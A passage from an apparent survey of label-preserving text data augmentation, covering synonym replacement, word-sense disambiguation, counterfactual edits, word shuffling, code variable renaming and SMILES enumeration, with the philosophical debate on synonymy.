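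Most of the remaining faults involve register or connotation. Register is the level of formality or the setting a word belongs to. "Plunk for" is informal, and "indorse" is an old spelling that now looks like a mistake outside legal writing. Connotation is the attitude a word suggests beyond what it refers to. "Regime" can refer to the same ministers as "government", but usually implies that the speaker disapproves. Even "endorse" differs a little from "back", since people can back a government privately but normally endorse it in public.

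A replacement must also fit the sentence's grammar. To replace "backed" in "She backed the government", a program would have to write "supported" or "plumped for", with the past-tense ending on the first word of the phrase. Coulombe ranks words from easiest to hardest to replace as adverbs, adjectives, nouns and verbs. Verbs are hardest because each one goes with particular kinds of subject and object. His programs therefore often replaced only adverbs and adjectives.

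Words that are interchangeable in one context may not be in a fixed phrase. Jurafsky and Martin observe that "big" and "large" can both describe a plane with the same meaning, but a "big sister" is an older sister and a "large sister" is not. They conclude that synonymy is a relation between senses rather than words. They add that, in practice, people use the term for words that are only roughly synonymous.

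Synonyms taken from another source may include antonyms. Coulombe found that some thesauruses return antonyms among their synonyms, so a program may need a dictionary of antonyms to filter them out. Word embeddings have a similar weakness because they reflect which words appear near each other. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the word closest to "up" is often "down". The two words appear in the same kinds of sentence and share almost all of their meaning except direction.

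### Meaning beyond the word

An idiom's meaning belongs to the whole phrase, so replacing one word with a synonym can change it. The idiom "kicked the bucket" means "died," but "kicked the pail" has only its literal meaning, even though "bucket" and "pail" are near-synonyms.

Irony depends on the situation and often on exaggeration. When a passenger whose train has broken down says "What a magnificent start", the remark is a complaint. Replacing "magnificent" with "satisfactory" weakens the exaggeration, and a reader may then take the remark at face value. Although both words express approval, swapping them can reverse the meaning the speaker intended.

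The meaning of a word can also depend on the sentences around it. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, discuss the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth". "Study" could mean the research or the published document, but the next sentence mentions "the report", which shows that it means the document. So "paper" is a good replacement and "investigation" a poor one, but a program that processes one sentence at a time cannot determine this. Editing one sentence can also change the meaning of another. In the review "The first film was superb. This one is the opposite", the verdict in the second sentence depends on the first.

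Coulombe also allows replacing a word with a more general one, such as "tulip" with "flower", but advises against the reverse. In a simple statement, this loses detail without making anything false, since anyone who bought a tulip bought a flower. But "I did not buy a tulip" is true of someone who bought only a rose, while "I did not buy a flower" is false. Likewise, "Every tulip in the shop is red" can become false when "tulip" is replaced with "flower", because the shop may also sell white lilies. Which direction is safe depends on words such as "not" and "every" elsewhere in the sentence.

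Synonyms are even harder to swap safely in reports of what people think. Jurafsky and Martin list "filbert" and "hazelnut" as synonyms, and swapping them never changes the truth of a sentence about what a cake contains. But suppose Anna knows there are hazelnuts in the cake and does not know the word "filbert". Then "Anna believes that there are hazelnuts in the cake" is true, but many philosophers would call "Anna believes that there are filberts in the cake" false, or at least misleading. The same can happen after "doubts that", "hopes that" and "said that". A rule for replacing synonyms would need to recognise these contexts and leave the words inside them unchanged.

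### Do exact synonyms exist?

Nelson Goodman argued in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949) that no two different words have exactly the same meaning. Two words can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning. For example, "centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing, but a picture of a centaur is not a picture of a unicorn. Goodman therefore required that longer expressions containing synonyms, such as "centaur-picture" and "unicorn-picture", also apply to the same things.

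No pair of words can meet this requirement. The phrase "a couch that is not a sofa" is a description of a couch that is not a sofa, even if no such furniture exists, but it is not a description of a sofa that is not a couch. The two compound expressions therefore apply to different things, and the same is true for any other pair of words. Goodman concluded that words are only more or less alike in meaning, and that they can be alike enough for the purpose at hand. His test is arguably too strict, because it counts differences in wording that few speakers would consider differences in meaning. But his conclusion about degrees of likeness does not depend on the test, and that conclusion suits data augmentation, where the purpose is to keep a label.

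In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine attacked the idea that some sentences, such as "No bachelor is married", are true purely because of what their words mean. Defenders of the idea would say that "bachelor" is a synonym of "unmarried man", so Quine asked what makes the two synonymous. He argued that a dictionary cannot answer this, because a lexicographer only reports synonyms that speakers already use.

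Quine then considered defining synonyms as expressions that can replace each other in any sentence without changing its truth. His counterexample was "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". If every animal that has one has the other, the phrases are interchangeable in ordinary factual statements, although they plainly differ in meaning. In a language with the word "necessarily", they are not interchangeable, because creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but don't necessarily have kidneys. However, Quine held that we can only explain this use of "necessarily" by relying on truth by meaning, which was the notion in question. He also set aside poetic quality and psychological associations, in which he thought no two expressions were ever the same. This excludes register and connotation, which make many automatic replacements fail.

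H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson defended synonymy in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). We don't believe someone who says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, but we don't understand someone who says that the three-year-old is an adult. People largely agree when they sort new examples into these two kinds of claim. Grice and Strawson took this agreement as evidence that the distinction is real, even if nobody can define it without going in a circle. They also argued that without sameness of meaning we could not ask what a sentence means, since a good answer is another sentence with the same meaning.

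The reply to Quine is a convincing account of what speakers can do, but it is little help to a programmer. People may reliably recognise equivalent wordings without having a rule that a program could follow, and Quine's objections still stand on this point.

Computational linguists have mostly settled for approximate equivalence. Coulombe quotes a standard definition of a paraphrase as another wording, in the same language, with the same content. One of his examples is "I finished my work" and "I completed my assignment". Even these are not exact equivalents, since a painter's work need not be an assignment. Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy, in *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), call such pairs quasi-paraphrases. Because approximate equivalence is itself hard to define, they list 25 operations that produce it, such as replacing synonyms and switching between active and passive. They checked the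 list against samples from two collections of paraphrases. A programmer can use the list to choose which kinds of change to try, but none is guaranteed to work in a given sentence. Coulombe also quotes a stricter ideal, in which a paraphrase keeps the meaning, sounds natural and differs from the original as much as possible. The last requirement conflicts with the first, because each further change could alter the meaning.

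### Choosing the sense automatically

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of picking a word's sense in context from a fixed list. Navigli's *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* traces interest in it to the first proposals for machine translation, including a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver. The simplest method is to always pick the most common sense. Coulombe's program instead chose the synset whose definitions and examples were most similar to the words around the target.

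Large language models are now much better at identifying which sense of a word is meant. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were about as good as systems built for the task. Philippov and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 83.2 out of 100 on a standard test in that work, against 83.0 for the specialised system ConSeC. On a random 400 items from the same test, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert 91.25.

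By September 2026, the best models identified the correct sense of a word about 95% of the time. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context, all with more than one sense. In the main version of the test, models read the passage and chose from a numbered list of the word's WordNet senses. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, which are too close to rank. Always picking the most common sense scored 61.6%.

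Part of the improvement came from correcting the test's labels. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original labels and 95.6% after two rounds of correction. An earlier team made the first round, and Philippov and colleagues made the second, changing a label only when at least two of three professional lexicographers independently chose the same new sense. They sent the lexicographers only the cases in which versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label, so the corrections could only favour models like it. But Claude Fable 5, which was not available when they selected the cases, gained 3.3 points from the second round, almost as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

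The remaining errors are concentrated in cases that experts also find difficult. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 of these cases, and all three chose the same sense in only 35.5%. On the 307 that kept a usable label, the three best models scored between 65% and 68%. The lexicographers disagreed, for example, on "says" in a newspaper quotation. WordNet has separate senses for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring it as an opinion, and the lexicographers could not tell whether the speaker had spoken or written the words.

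Philippov and colleagues then merged senses that their own dictionary treats as one concept. After this, all three experts agreed in 63.1% of cases, and the models' accuracy rose to about 87%. A shorter list is easier to choose from, so some rise was inevitable. To measure this effect, they also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes, which raised the models' accuracy by only about half as much. Experts and models therefore seem to miss largely the same distinctions, many of which do not matter to a reader.

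That is encouraging for a programmer who wants synonyms, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Philippov and colleagues trained a small model on labels that a larger one had corrected. The small model scored 90.5% on the same test and costs about 13 cents per million words.

Language models still handle rare word senses poorly. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *BALANCER*, give the example of a "final shot" delayed by trouble with a rocket's upper stage, where "shot" means a launch attempt but a model may take it for gunfire. They trained several small language models to choose between word senses. This improved results on ordinary tests but worsened them on two collections of hard and unusual cases. They attribute the decline to training data dominated by common senses. Their system collects the same number of example sentences for each possible sense before it decides, and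 it set new records on both collections. A program that augments medical or engineering texts would encounter unusual senses far more often than they appear in standard tests.

Even when a word's sense is known, its listed synonyms may not fit the sentence. In another of Philippov and colleagues' cases, a court found "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two of the three lexicographers and all three of the best models took "evidence" in its everyday sense of a reason to believe something. WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "grounds", but "no grounds the jury was driven by passion" is ungrammatical. "No sign that the jury was driven by passion" would work, but WordNet does not list "sign" as a synonym for that sense.

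## Why can one edit keep some labels and change others?

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. Replacing "evidence" with "grounds" in the sentence about the jury keeps the sense but breaks the grammar, so a topic classifier could still train on the result with the label "law", but a grammaticality classifier could not train on it as "grammatical". Similarly, cropping a photograph of a car to one wheel matters more when the dataset also has a "wheel" class.

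### Five edits and five tasks

Consider the sentence "Rossi's new film did not disappoint Weber" and the label it has in each of five tasks.

- Topic classification gives it the label "film".
- Sentiment classification gives it the label "positive".
- Entailment, also known as natural language inference, takes a pair of sentences. The label says whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). If the second sentence is "Rossi's film disappointed Weber", the label is "contradiction".
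- Name tagging gives every word its own label. "Rossi's" and "Weber" get "person", and the other five words get "not a name".
- Grammaticality gives it the label "acceptable".

The table shows what happens to each label when a program edits the sentence. In the entailment task, the second sentence of the pair stays the same.

| Edit | New sentence | Topic | Sentiment | Entailment | Name tags | Grammaticality |
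|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Rossi's new movie did not disappoint Weber | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Deleted "not" | Rossi's new film did disappoint Weber | Kept | Now negative | Now entailment | Kept, with one tag fewer | Kept |
| Swapped names | Weber's new film did not disappoint Rossi | Kept | Kept | Now neutral | Kept | Kept |
| Shuffled words | disappoint new Weber did film Rossi's not | Kept | Unclear | Undefined | Kept, if each tag moves with its word | Now unacceptable |
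| Passive voice | Weber was not disappointed by Rossi's new film | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, if each tag moves with its word | Kept |

Some of these results depend on the details of the task. If the second sentence of the pair were "Rossi has made a film", the label would be "entailment" with or without "not". If the sentiment task asked only about Rossi's film, the sentence with swapped names would have no sentiment to classify, because it is about Weber's film.

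The result also depends on how the program makes the edit. A correct passive swaps the two nouns and changes the verb. One of the augmented examples that Pluščec and Šnajder list under passive voice changes "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" to "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", which reverses the meaning.

### What keeping the meaning guarantees

Write m(x) for the meaning of a text x. Some labels depend only on the meaning, so the correct labelling has the form f(x) = g(m(x)), where g is a rule that assigns labels to meanings. If an edit T keeps the meaning, then m(T(x)) = m(x), and

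f(T(x)) = g(m(T(x))) = g(m(x)) = f(x).

Topic, sentiment and entailment labels depend almost entirely on a text's meaning, so a perfect paraphrase preserves all three. This is why researchers looking for a general text transformation have concentrated on paraphrase.

Keeping the meaning is enough to keep such labels, but it isn't necessary, because g can give many meanings the same label. For example, "Rossi's film disappointed Weber" and "Rossi's film did not disappoint Weber" contradict each other but have the same topic. An edit can change more without changing the label when the labels are coarser. Any edit that keeps a review's star rating also keeps its label as "positive" or "negative", but an edit can turn five stars into four without making the review negative.

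*Transplant Then Regenerate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom. A large language model writes passages to go before and after a training text, then writes a new text to fill the gap between them. The new text must match the original's theme, length and style but introduce new content. For film reviews, the new texts scored 0.39 on a measure of how far the meaning had moved from the original, against 0.20 for back-translation. With few labelled reviews to start from, a classifier trained with these texts reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% using a language model's paraphrases and 52.3% without augmentation. Accuracy varied by about seven points between runs, and it is only indirect evidence that the new texts kept the original labels.

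An edit that keeps a text's meaning can still change labels that depend on its form. Changing "commence" to "start" keeps the meaning but may turn a formal sentence into a neutral one. Paraphrasing a novelist's sentence replaces the wording that a program for identifying authors has to learn from. Pluščec and Šnajder list a synonym replacement that turned "Being late is terrible" into "Be behind are bad", which is still negative in sentiment but no longer grammatical.

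### Small edits that change the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,440 film reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around "realistic" to make it sarcastic. Two workers editing the same review usually changed different words, and their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, so a review's label often doesn't depend on any single word or phrase.

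Kaushik and colleagues did the same for entailment. In one example, the first sentence describes an older man with glasses. "The man has no glasses" contradicts it, "The man wears glasses" follows from it, and "The man wears bifocals" is neutral, since his glasses may be of another kind.

They then trained classifiers on 1,707 of the original reviews and tested them on both versions of other reviews. A simple linear classifier, which weighs a review's words and ignores their order, scored 80.0% on the originals and 51.0% on the edited versions, about the same as guessing. BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. On entailment, even after training on 500,000 original pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on original pairs but only 54.3% on pairs whose first sentence the workers had edited.

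The linear classifier had learned that "horror" signals a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. The editors had no reason to change such words, so in the combined data each one appears under both labels and no longer predicts the label. Training on the original and edited reviews together raised accuracy on edited reviews to 87.3% for the linear classifier and 95.1% for BERT. BERT also did better on other kinds of text after training on the combined data than after training on the same number of original reviews, scoring 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Part of the gain on edited reviews may come from the editors' habits, because BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

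This method, called counterfactually augmented data, changes the label on purpose, so it works only if someone knows the new label. The workers supplied it, taking about five minutes per review. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated such examples by machine and allowed larger edits than the workers made. In some settings, their examples improved sentiment classifiers more than the handwritten ones did.

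Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits for testing instead of training. Researchers who knew ten datasets well made small changes to test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. A contrast set is a group of such variants around one original. Which words matter varies with the task:

- Changing "worn" to "banned" in a question about school uniforms turned an argument against the proposal into one for it.
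- Changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reversed the order of two events.
- Changing "demanded talks with local US commanders" to "demanded talks with great urgency" changed the grammatical structure, because "with" now describes the demand and not the talks.

A BERT classifier for film reviews scored 93.8% on the original test examples and 84.2% on the edited ones. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension with numerical reasoning, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The edited reviews were no harder for people, as team members who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

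Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set using a distance between texts, but they relied on expert judgement to decide which edits were small. They also advise against automating the edits, since a program that can edit an example so that its label changes must usually be able to do the task already.

### The same words in a different order

An edit can change a sentence's meaning without adding or removing words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) compares "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". Swapping the place names keeps the topic, travel, and the tags marking each name as a place, but it changes the label in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

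"PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" uses a program that swaps words or phrases of the same type, such as two places or two adjectives, and keeps a result only if a language model scores it about as natural as the original. Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning. The meanings differed in 67% of pairs from the question site Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia. The judges accepted 94.9% of back-translated pairs, made by translating a sentence into another language and back, as paraphrases.

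Swapping two words doesn't always change a sentence's meaning. Five judges split three to two on whether asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music means the same as asking it with the centuries swapped. Difference is symmetric, so the order matters much less here than in a question about flights from one city to another.

BERT, trained on ordinary pairs of Quora questions, classified 90.5% of new ordinary pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the swapped pairs from Quora, mostly because it treated any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases. Adding about 12,000 swapped pairs to its training data raised its accuracy on swapped pairs to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged. With the same added data, a model that ignores longer-range word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on swapped pairs.

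### Why a model's answer can survive when the label does not

Other experiments seem to suggest that word order hardly matters. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and two related models on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They used only examples that a model had classified correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. Half the examples came from each class, so guessing would match the original label half the time. The models still gave the original label in 76% to 89% of cases on five of the tasks, but in only 51% on the sixth, which was judging grammaticality.

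These percentages measure agreement with the old labels, which may no longer be correct. For grammaticality, the models correctly classified most of the shuffled sentences as unacceptable. They matched the old label only half the time because half the sentences had been acceptable before shuffling. High agreement here would have meant that the models failed to detect the change.

Pham and colleagues measured the models' invariance, which neither implies label preservation nor follows from it. A model can keep its answer when the correct label changes, as BERT often did on swapped pairs, or change its answer when the correct label stays the same. Pluščec and Šnajder reproduce a case in which replacing "runner" with "racer" changed a model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests language models on synonym and syntax changes that preserve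 a sentence's truth conditions. Research of this kind has repeatedly found that harmless rewording changes scores.

The models kept their answers after the words were shuffled partly because they could rely on single words to solve the benchmarks. Pham and colleagues took film reviews that a model classified correctly in every shuffled version and identified the most influential word in each. Whenever a dictionary of opinion words listed that word as positive, as with "thrilling", the review was positive. When the dictionary listed it as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. In tasks with two sentences, parts of the network matched similar words across the pair regardless of position. A reader could also guess the sentiment of many shuffled reviews, so some of these labels probably remained correct.

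Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied entailment, where the correct label is harder to defend. They argue that shuffled sentences express no claim that could be true or false, so entailment between them is "technically undefined". They shuffled each pair in a standard test 100 times, moving every word from its place. For pairs that RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, had classified correctly in normal order, it gave the original label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average. It gave the original label at least once for 98.7% of all pairs, but a model guessing among three labels would almost certainly do so at least once in 100 attempts.

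Two experts then labelled 200 shuffled pairs for which RoBERTa had given the original label. One matched that label 58% of the time and the other 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The comparison overstates RoBERTa's advantage because the team chose only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. Still, the experts could not reliably recover the label from the shuffled words.

How much word order matters depends on what else the words reveal. Someone who reads "ball the chased dog the" can guess that the dog chased the ball, but the words "Florida", "New York", "from" and "to" don't show which way a flight is going. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) found that models are more likely to keep their answers after shuffling when the words themselves make the order largely redundant. The models' answers on film-review sentiment almost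 always stayed the same, but on one entailment task, agreement between answers before and after shuffling fell almost to chance when order carried more information. Light shuffling does little harm in some tasks. When *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) shuffled 5% of the words by at most five places, a small Llama model lost only 0.6% accuracy in answering questions about research papers.

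Models can learn to reject scrambled text without getting worse at the task. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) found this for nine kinds of destructive edit. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs for which at least one shuffled version received the original label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs was 90.8%, compared with 90.5% before. The model had therefore learned a tolerance of shuffling that the task did not require.

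### Labels on single words

In name tagging, a program that edits the sentence must also edit the list of tags. "Rossi's new film did not disappoint Weber" has seven words and seven tags, with "person" in positions one and seven. The passive version, "Weber was not disappointed by Rossi's new film," has eight words, with the names in positions one and six. If the program copied the old tags, "Weber" would still be tagged as a person, but "Rossi's" would lose its tag and "new" would be tagged as a person. Replacing "Florida" with "New York" adds a word, which needs its own tag, and common schemes tag the first word of a name differently from the words that continue it. Back-translation can cause a similar problem in question answering if the label is the position of the answer in a passage.

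Word-level labels also make it easier to swap parts of sentences. In *Substructure Substitution* (2021), Shi, Livescu and Gimpel generate new examples by replacing part of a sentence with another part that has the same label. For part-of-speech tagging, where each word's label is a category such as noun or verb, the program can exchange "a book" in "I have a book" for "an orange" in "They ate an orange". This produces "They ate a book", which is odd, but every tag is right. The same method works for name tagging, where one person's name can replace another's. The program uses the existing annotations to find replacements that keep the labels correct, so it doesn't need to know whether the meaning has survived.

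Shi and colleagues compared augmentation methods on part-of-speech tagging in five languages with little training data. Average accuracy was 92.4% without augmentation and 93.0% with same-label substitution. Shuffling lowered it to 86.8%. Replacing random words with a language model's suggestions lowered it to 87.1%, probably because a suggested word keeps the original word's tag even when it is a different part of speech.

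The guarantee does not hold when the label applies to the whole text. Shi and colleagues adapted the method by swapping pieces of text between examples of the same class. This can turn two positive sentences about a book and a film into "I the movie book", still labelled "positive". The swap can also make the label wrong. "This is not a bad film" and "This is a great film" are both positive, but replacing "great" in the second with "bad" from the first gives "This is a bad film".

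The adapted method nevertheless improved classifiers trained on little data. With about 600 training sentences from news articles, it raised topic accuracy from 44.8% to 87.0%, and shuffling raised it to 86.3%. This fits the table, where every edit preserved the topic. With about 800 sentences from film reviews rated on a five-point scale, accuracy was 23.3% without augmentation, 38.9% with shuffling and 45.8% with the adapted method. But synonym replacement reached only 39.0%, although it should preserve sentiment much better than shuffling.

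## Is the problem that text is discrete?

Text is discrete, meaning that it consists of separate symbols with nothing in between. This causes trouble, but it doesn't rule out label-preserving transformations. Computer programs and written chemical structures are also strings of separate symbols, and both have transformations that preserve labels exactly. Researchers often cite discreteness to explain why such transformations are harder to find for text. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2021) cites it along with text's complex syntax and meaning.

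### What the explanation gets right

Digital images are discrete too, since they store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. But nearby values look alike, so nobody will notice if a program changes a pixel from 120 to 121, and an engineer who finds that brightening an image by 40 preserves its label can assume that brightening it by 20 does too. Words have no such order, so no word is one small step away from "good". Its neighbours in the dictionary include "goodbye", and even word embeddings often put opposites close together.

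The share of words changed also does not measure how strong a transformation is, because replacing one word of "the actors are fantastic" can either keep or reverse the label.

Counting changed pixels would be just as misleading. Adding a ten-pixel bar across the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7, although this alters only 1.3% of a 28 by 28 image. Brightening a photograph of a cat changes every pixel, but it is safe because engineers know that this kind of change leaves the cat recognizable.

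According to Coulombe, the closest thing to a continuous change in text is light noise, such as changing a few letters or punctuation marks. He treats light noise as preserving meaning and strong noise as destroying it, but leaves open where the border lies. Changing even one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "The film is not good" becomes "The film is now good".

Some methods avoid the discreteness by adding noise to the vectors that represent words inside a model. These vectors can vary smoothly, so the strength of the change can be adjusted, as with images. But the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any actual sentence, so nobody can read the result and check its label.

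### Renaming the variables of a program

A variable is a name for a stored value. Renaming variables does not change what a program does, as long as each new name is used throughout the program and no two variables end up with the same name. For example, "total = price * count" can become "a = b * c". The rare exceptions are programs that look up their own variables by name.

*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines renaming as an infinite set of transformations, each of which specifies a variable and its new name. An engineer can draw the variable and name at random, much like the angle of a rotation, even though they are not numbers. If the label depends only on what the program does, as a label for security flaws does, every choice preserves it.

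No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike. For any program P, a program that runs P silently and then prints "done" behaves like one that prints "done" immediately only if P eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. But augmentation needs only a few rules that each produce an equivalent program.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, use six such rules and argue that each is correct. One turns "if p, do A, otherwise do B" into "if not p, do B, otherwise do A". Another turns a "for" loop, which updates a counter after each round, into a "while" loop with the update at the end of the repeated block. This fails if the block contains "continue", which skips the rest of the round and would now skip the update too. Their program therefore does not convert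 such loops.

One of the six rules is unsafe in Python. It rewrites `x += e` as `x = x + e`, which gives the same result for numbers but not always for lists. If `a` and `b` are two names for the list `[1]`, then `b += [2]` changes the shared list, so `a` also becomes `[1, 2]`. `b = b + [2]` creates a new list and leaves `a` as `[1]`. The program cannot determine from the Python code whether `x` is a number, so it applies the rule everywhere. He and colleagues expect few errors because their training programs mostly do arithmetic, but they did not count them.

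Training on programs with renamed variables can make a model much more robust to renaming. *ContraBERT* (2023) tested models on finding programs that do the same job, then renamed variables in the cases that a model got right. After eight renamings, the model trained with renamed copies and other alterations still got 64.9% of these cases right, compared with 29.1% for a model trained with only the other alterations.

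The effect on ordinary accuracy is less consistent. In *Boosting Source Code Learning with Text-Oriented Data Augmentation*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. Renaming methods, which are named blocks of code, raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 86.61% to 94.35%. The accuracy of CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code, rose only from 96.39% to 96.45%. With 1% of the training programs, renaming lowered CodeBERT's accuracy from 49.62% to 37.31%, although augmentation should help most when data are scarce. Renaming a method doesn't change which problem a program solves, so wrong labels cannot have caused the drop.

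Inserting random words into the code raised the small network's accuracy to 94.49%, about as much as renaming did, even though the insertions can stop a program from running. A broken program is often still recognisable as an attempt at the same problem, just as a news article with its words shuffled keeps its topic.

Training on transformations that preserve labels exactly also does not make a model robust to other harmless changes. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied 11 kinds of behaviour-preserving change to programs in two datasets, which lowered the models' scores at finding security flaws. Training on programs altered in the same way recovered 69.0% and 66.2% of the loss, but training on programs altered in a different way lowered scores further.

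Large language models can also be sensitive to such changes. In CruxEval, a model has to work out the output of a short program. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original programs, 42.2% when the type of loop was changed, and 87.0% after renaming. But in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), renaming lowered the same model's CruxEval score from 99.24% to about 76%, so the effect of renaming on this model is unclear.

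Renaming variables does not preserve every label. A model that identifies a program's author may rely on the author's naming habits, which renaming removes. When a model completes a half-written program, the correct answer changes with the input. If the first half now calls a variable b instead of i, the second half must too.

### Several strings for one molecule

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, adjacent letters are bonded atoms, and brackets enclose side branches. Hydrogen atoms are usually left out. Propane, a chain of three carbon atoms, is "CCC" starting from one end and "C(C)C" starting from the middle. Toluene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a seventh attached, can be written as seven strings, including "Cc1ccccc1" and "c1ccc(C)cc1", where the two 1s mark the atoms that bond to close the ring. A chemistry program can list these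 strings automatically, and the molecule's properties are the same whichever one is used.

In *SMILES Enumeration as Data Augmentation for Neural Network Modeling of Molecules*, Bjerrum (2017) trained a neural network to predict how strongly molecules block an enzyme. Listing the alternative strings for his 602 training molecules gave 79,143 training examples, about 130 per molecule. He scored the predictions for 71 other molecules with R², where 1 is perfect.

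| Strings used for the test molecules | Trained on one string per molecule | Trained on all strings |
|---|---|---|
| One standard string each | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| All alternative strings | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The network trained on standard strings had largely learned the notation's conventions, because it failed when the same molecules were written differently. Averaging the second network's predictions over all the strings for each molecule, the same orbit averaging used for images, raised R² to 0.68. Bjerrum notes that these scores are probably too high, because he also used the test molecules to choose the networks' settings. *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation* (2026) applies the method to a model that works out a molecule's structure from its infrared spectrum, and settles on six strings per molecule for a small experimental dataset.

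### Adding up and undoing changes

Rotating a picture by 20 degrees and then by 30 is the same as rotating it by 50, and rotating it by −50 degrees restores it, apart from a little blur. In their theory of averaging over orbits, Chen and colleagues write the first property as

φ(gh, x) = φ(g, φ(h, x)),

where φ(g, x) is the result of applying g to x, and gh means h followed by g. Renaming has both properties. Changing i to b and then b to k is the same as changing i to k, and changing k back to i undoes it.

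Synonym replacement has neither. The two words at each step in the table below share a WordNet synset, so a program that checks only whether two words are listed as synonyms would accept every step.

| Step | Sense the two words share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | They back the government |
| "back" to "support" | approve of | They support the government |
| "support" to "stand" | put up with something unpleasant | They stand the government |
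| "stand" to "resist" | withstand a force | They resist the government |

Three steps lead from supporting the government to opposing it because "support" and "stand" are polysemous, and each connects two senses. A program that always chose the right sense would never leave the first synset, but one that does so 95% of the time gets all three steps right only about 86% of the time. Starting again from the original sentence for each new copy prevents the errors from accumulating, but makes the copies less varied.

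Small rotations also accumulate, but an engineer can add up the angles and stop before a 6 becomes a 9. Nobody can do this with synonyms, because the distances from "back" to "support" and from "support" to "stand" are not numbers we can add.

Back-translation cannot be reversed either. "Film" and "movie" both become "film" in French, so the French sentence doesn't preserve which word the original used. But a transformation can be useful without being reversible, as random crops of photographs are. The combined strength of repeated crops is predictable, though, since keeping half of a picture and then half of the result leaves a quarter.

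### Nearly safe rules for English

If a few safe rules are enough for programs, a few might be enough for English. The best candidates change a sentence's punctuation, spelling or grammar but keep its main words.

Most changes to commas are harmless, but "No, critics liked it" and "No critics liked it" have opposite meanings. Commas can also change who a sentence is about. "The critics, who saw the whole film, loved it" means that all the critics loved it. Without the commas, it means only that the critics who saw the whole film loved it.

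Coulombe lets a program contract "she is" to "she's" but not expand "she's", on the principle that a program may create an ambiguity but not resolve one. Creating an ambiguity can also change a label, however. "She is finished" can mean that her career is over, and "She has finished" means that she has completed something. Both contract to "She's finished", so a reader may mistake bad news for good. Contracting can also break the grammar, as when "She is taller than he is" becomes "She is taller than he's".

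**Active to passive.** Coulombe's program draws a tree of the grammatical relations in a sentence, swaps the subject and object, and changes the verb. "A man eats an apple in the kitchen" becomes "An apple is eaten by a man in the kitchen". He classes this as preserving meaning. Noam Chomsky had given a counterexample in *Syntactic Structures* (1957):

- Everyone in the room knows at least two languages.
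- At least two languages are known by everyone in the room.

Suppose one person in the room knows only French and German, and another only Spanish and Italian. The active sentence is true, but the passive is false on its usual reading, which requires two languages that everybody shares. Many speakers can also give the passive the same meaning as the active, but a label based on the usual reading would still change. The conversion also fails for verbs such as "last", because "The film lasts two hours" has no passive.

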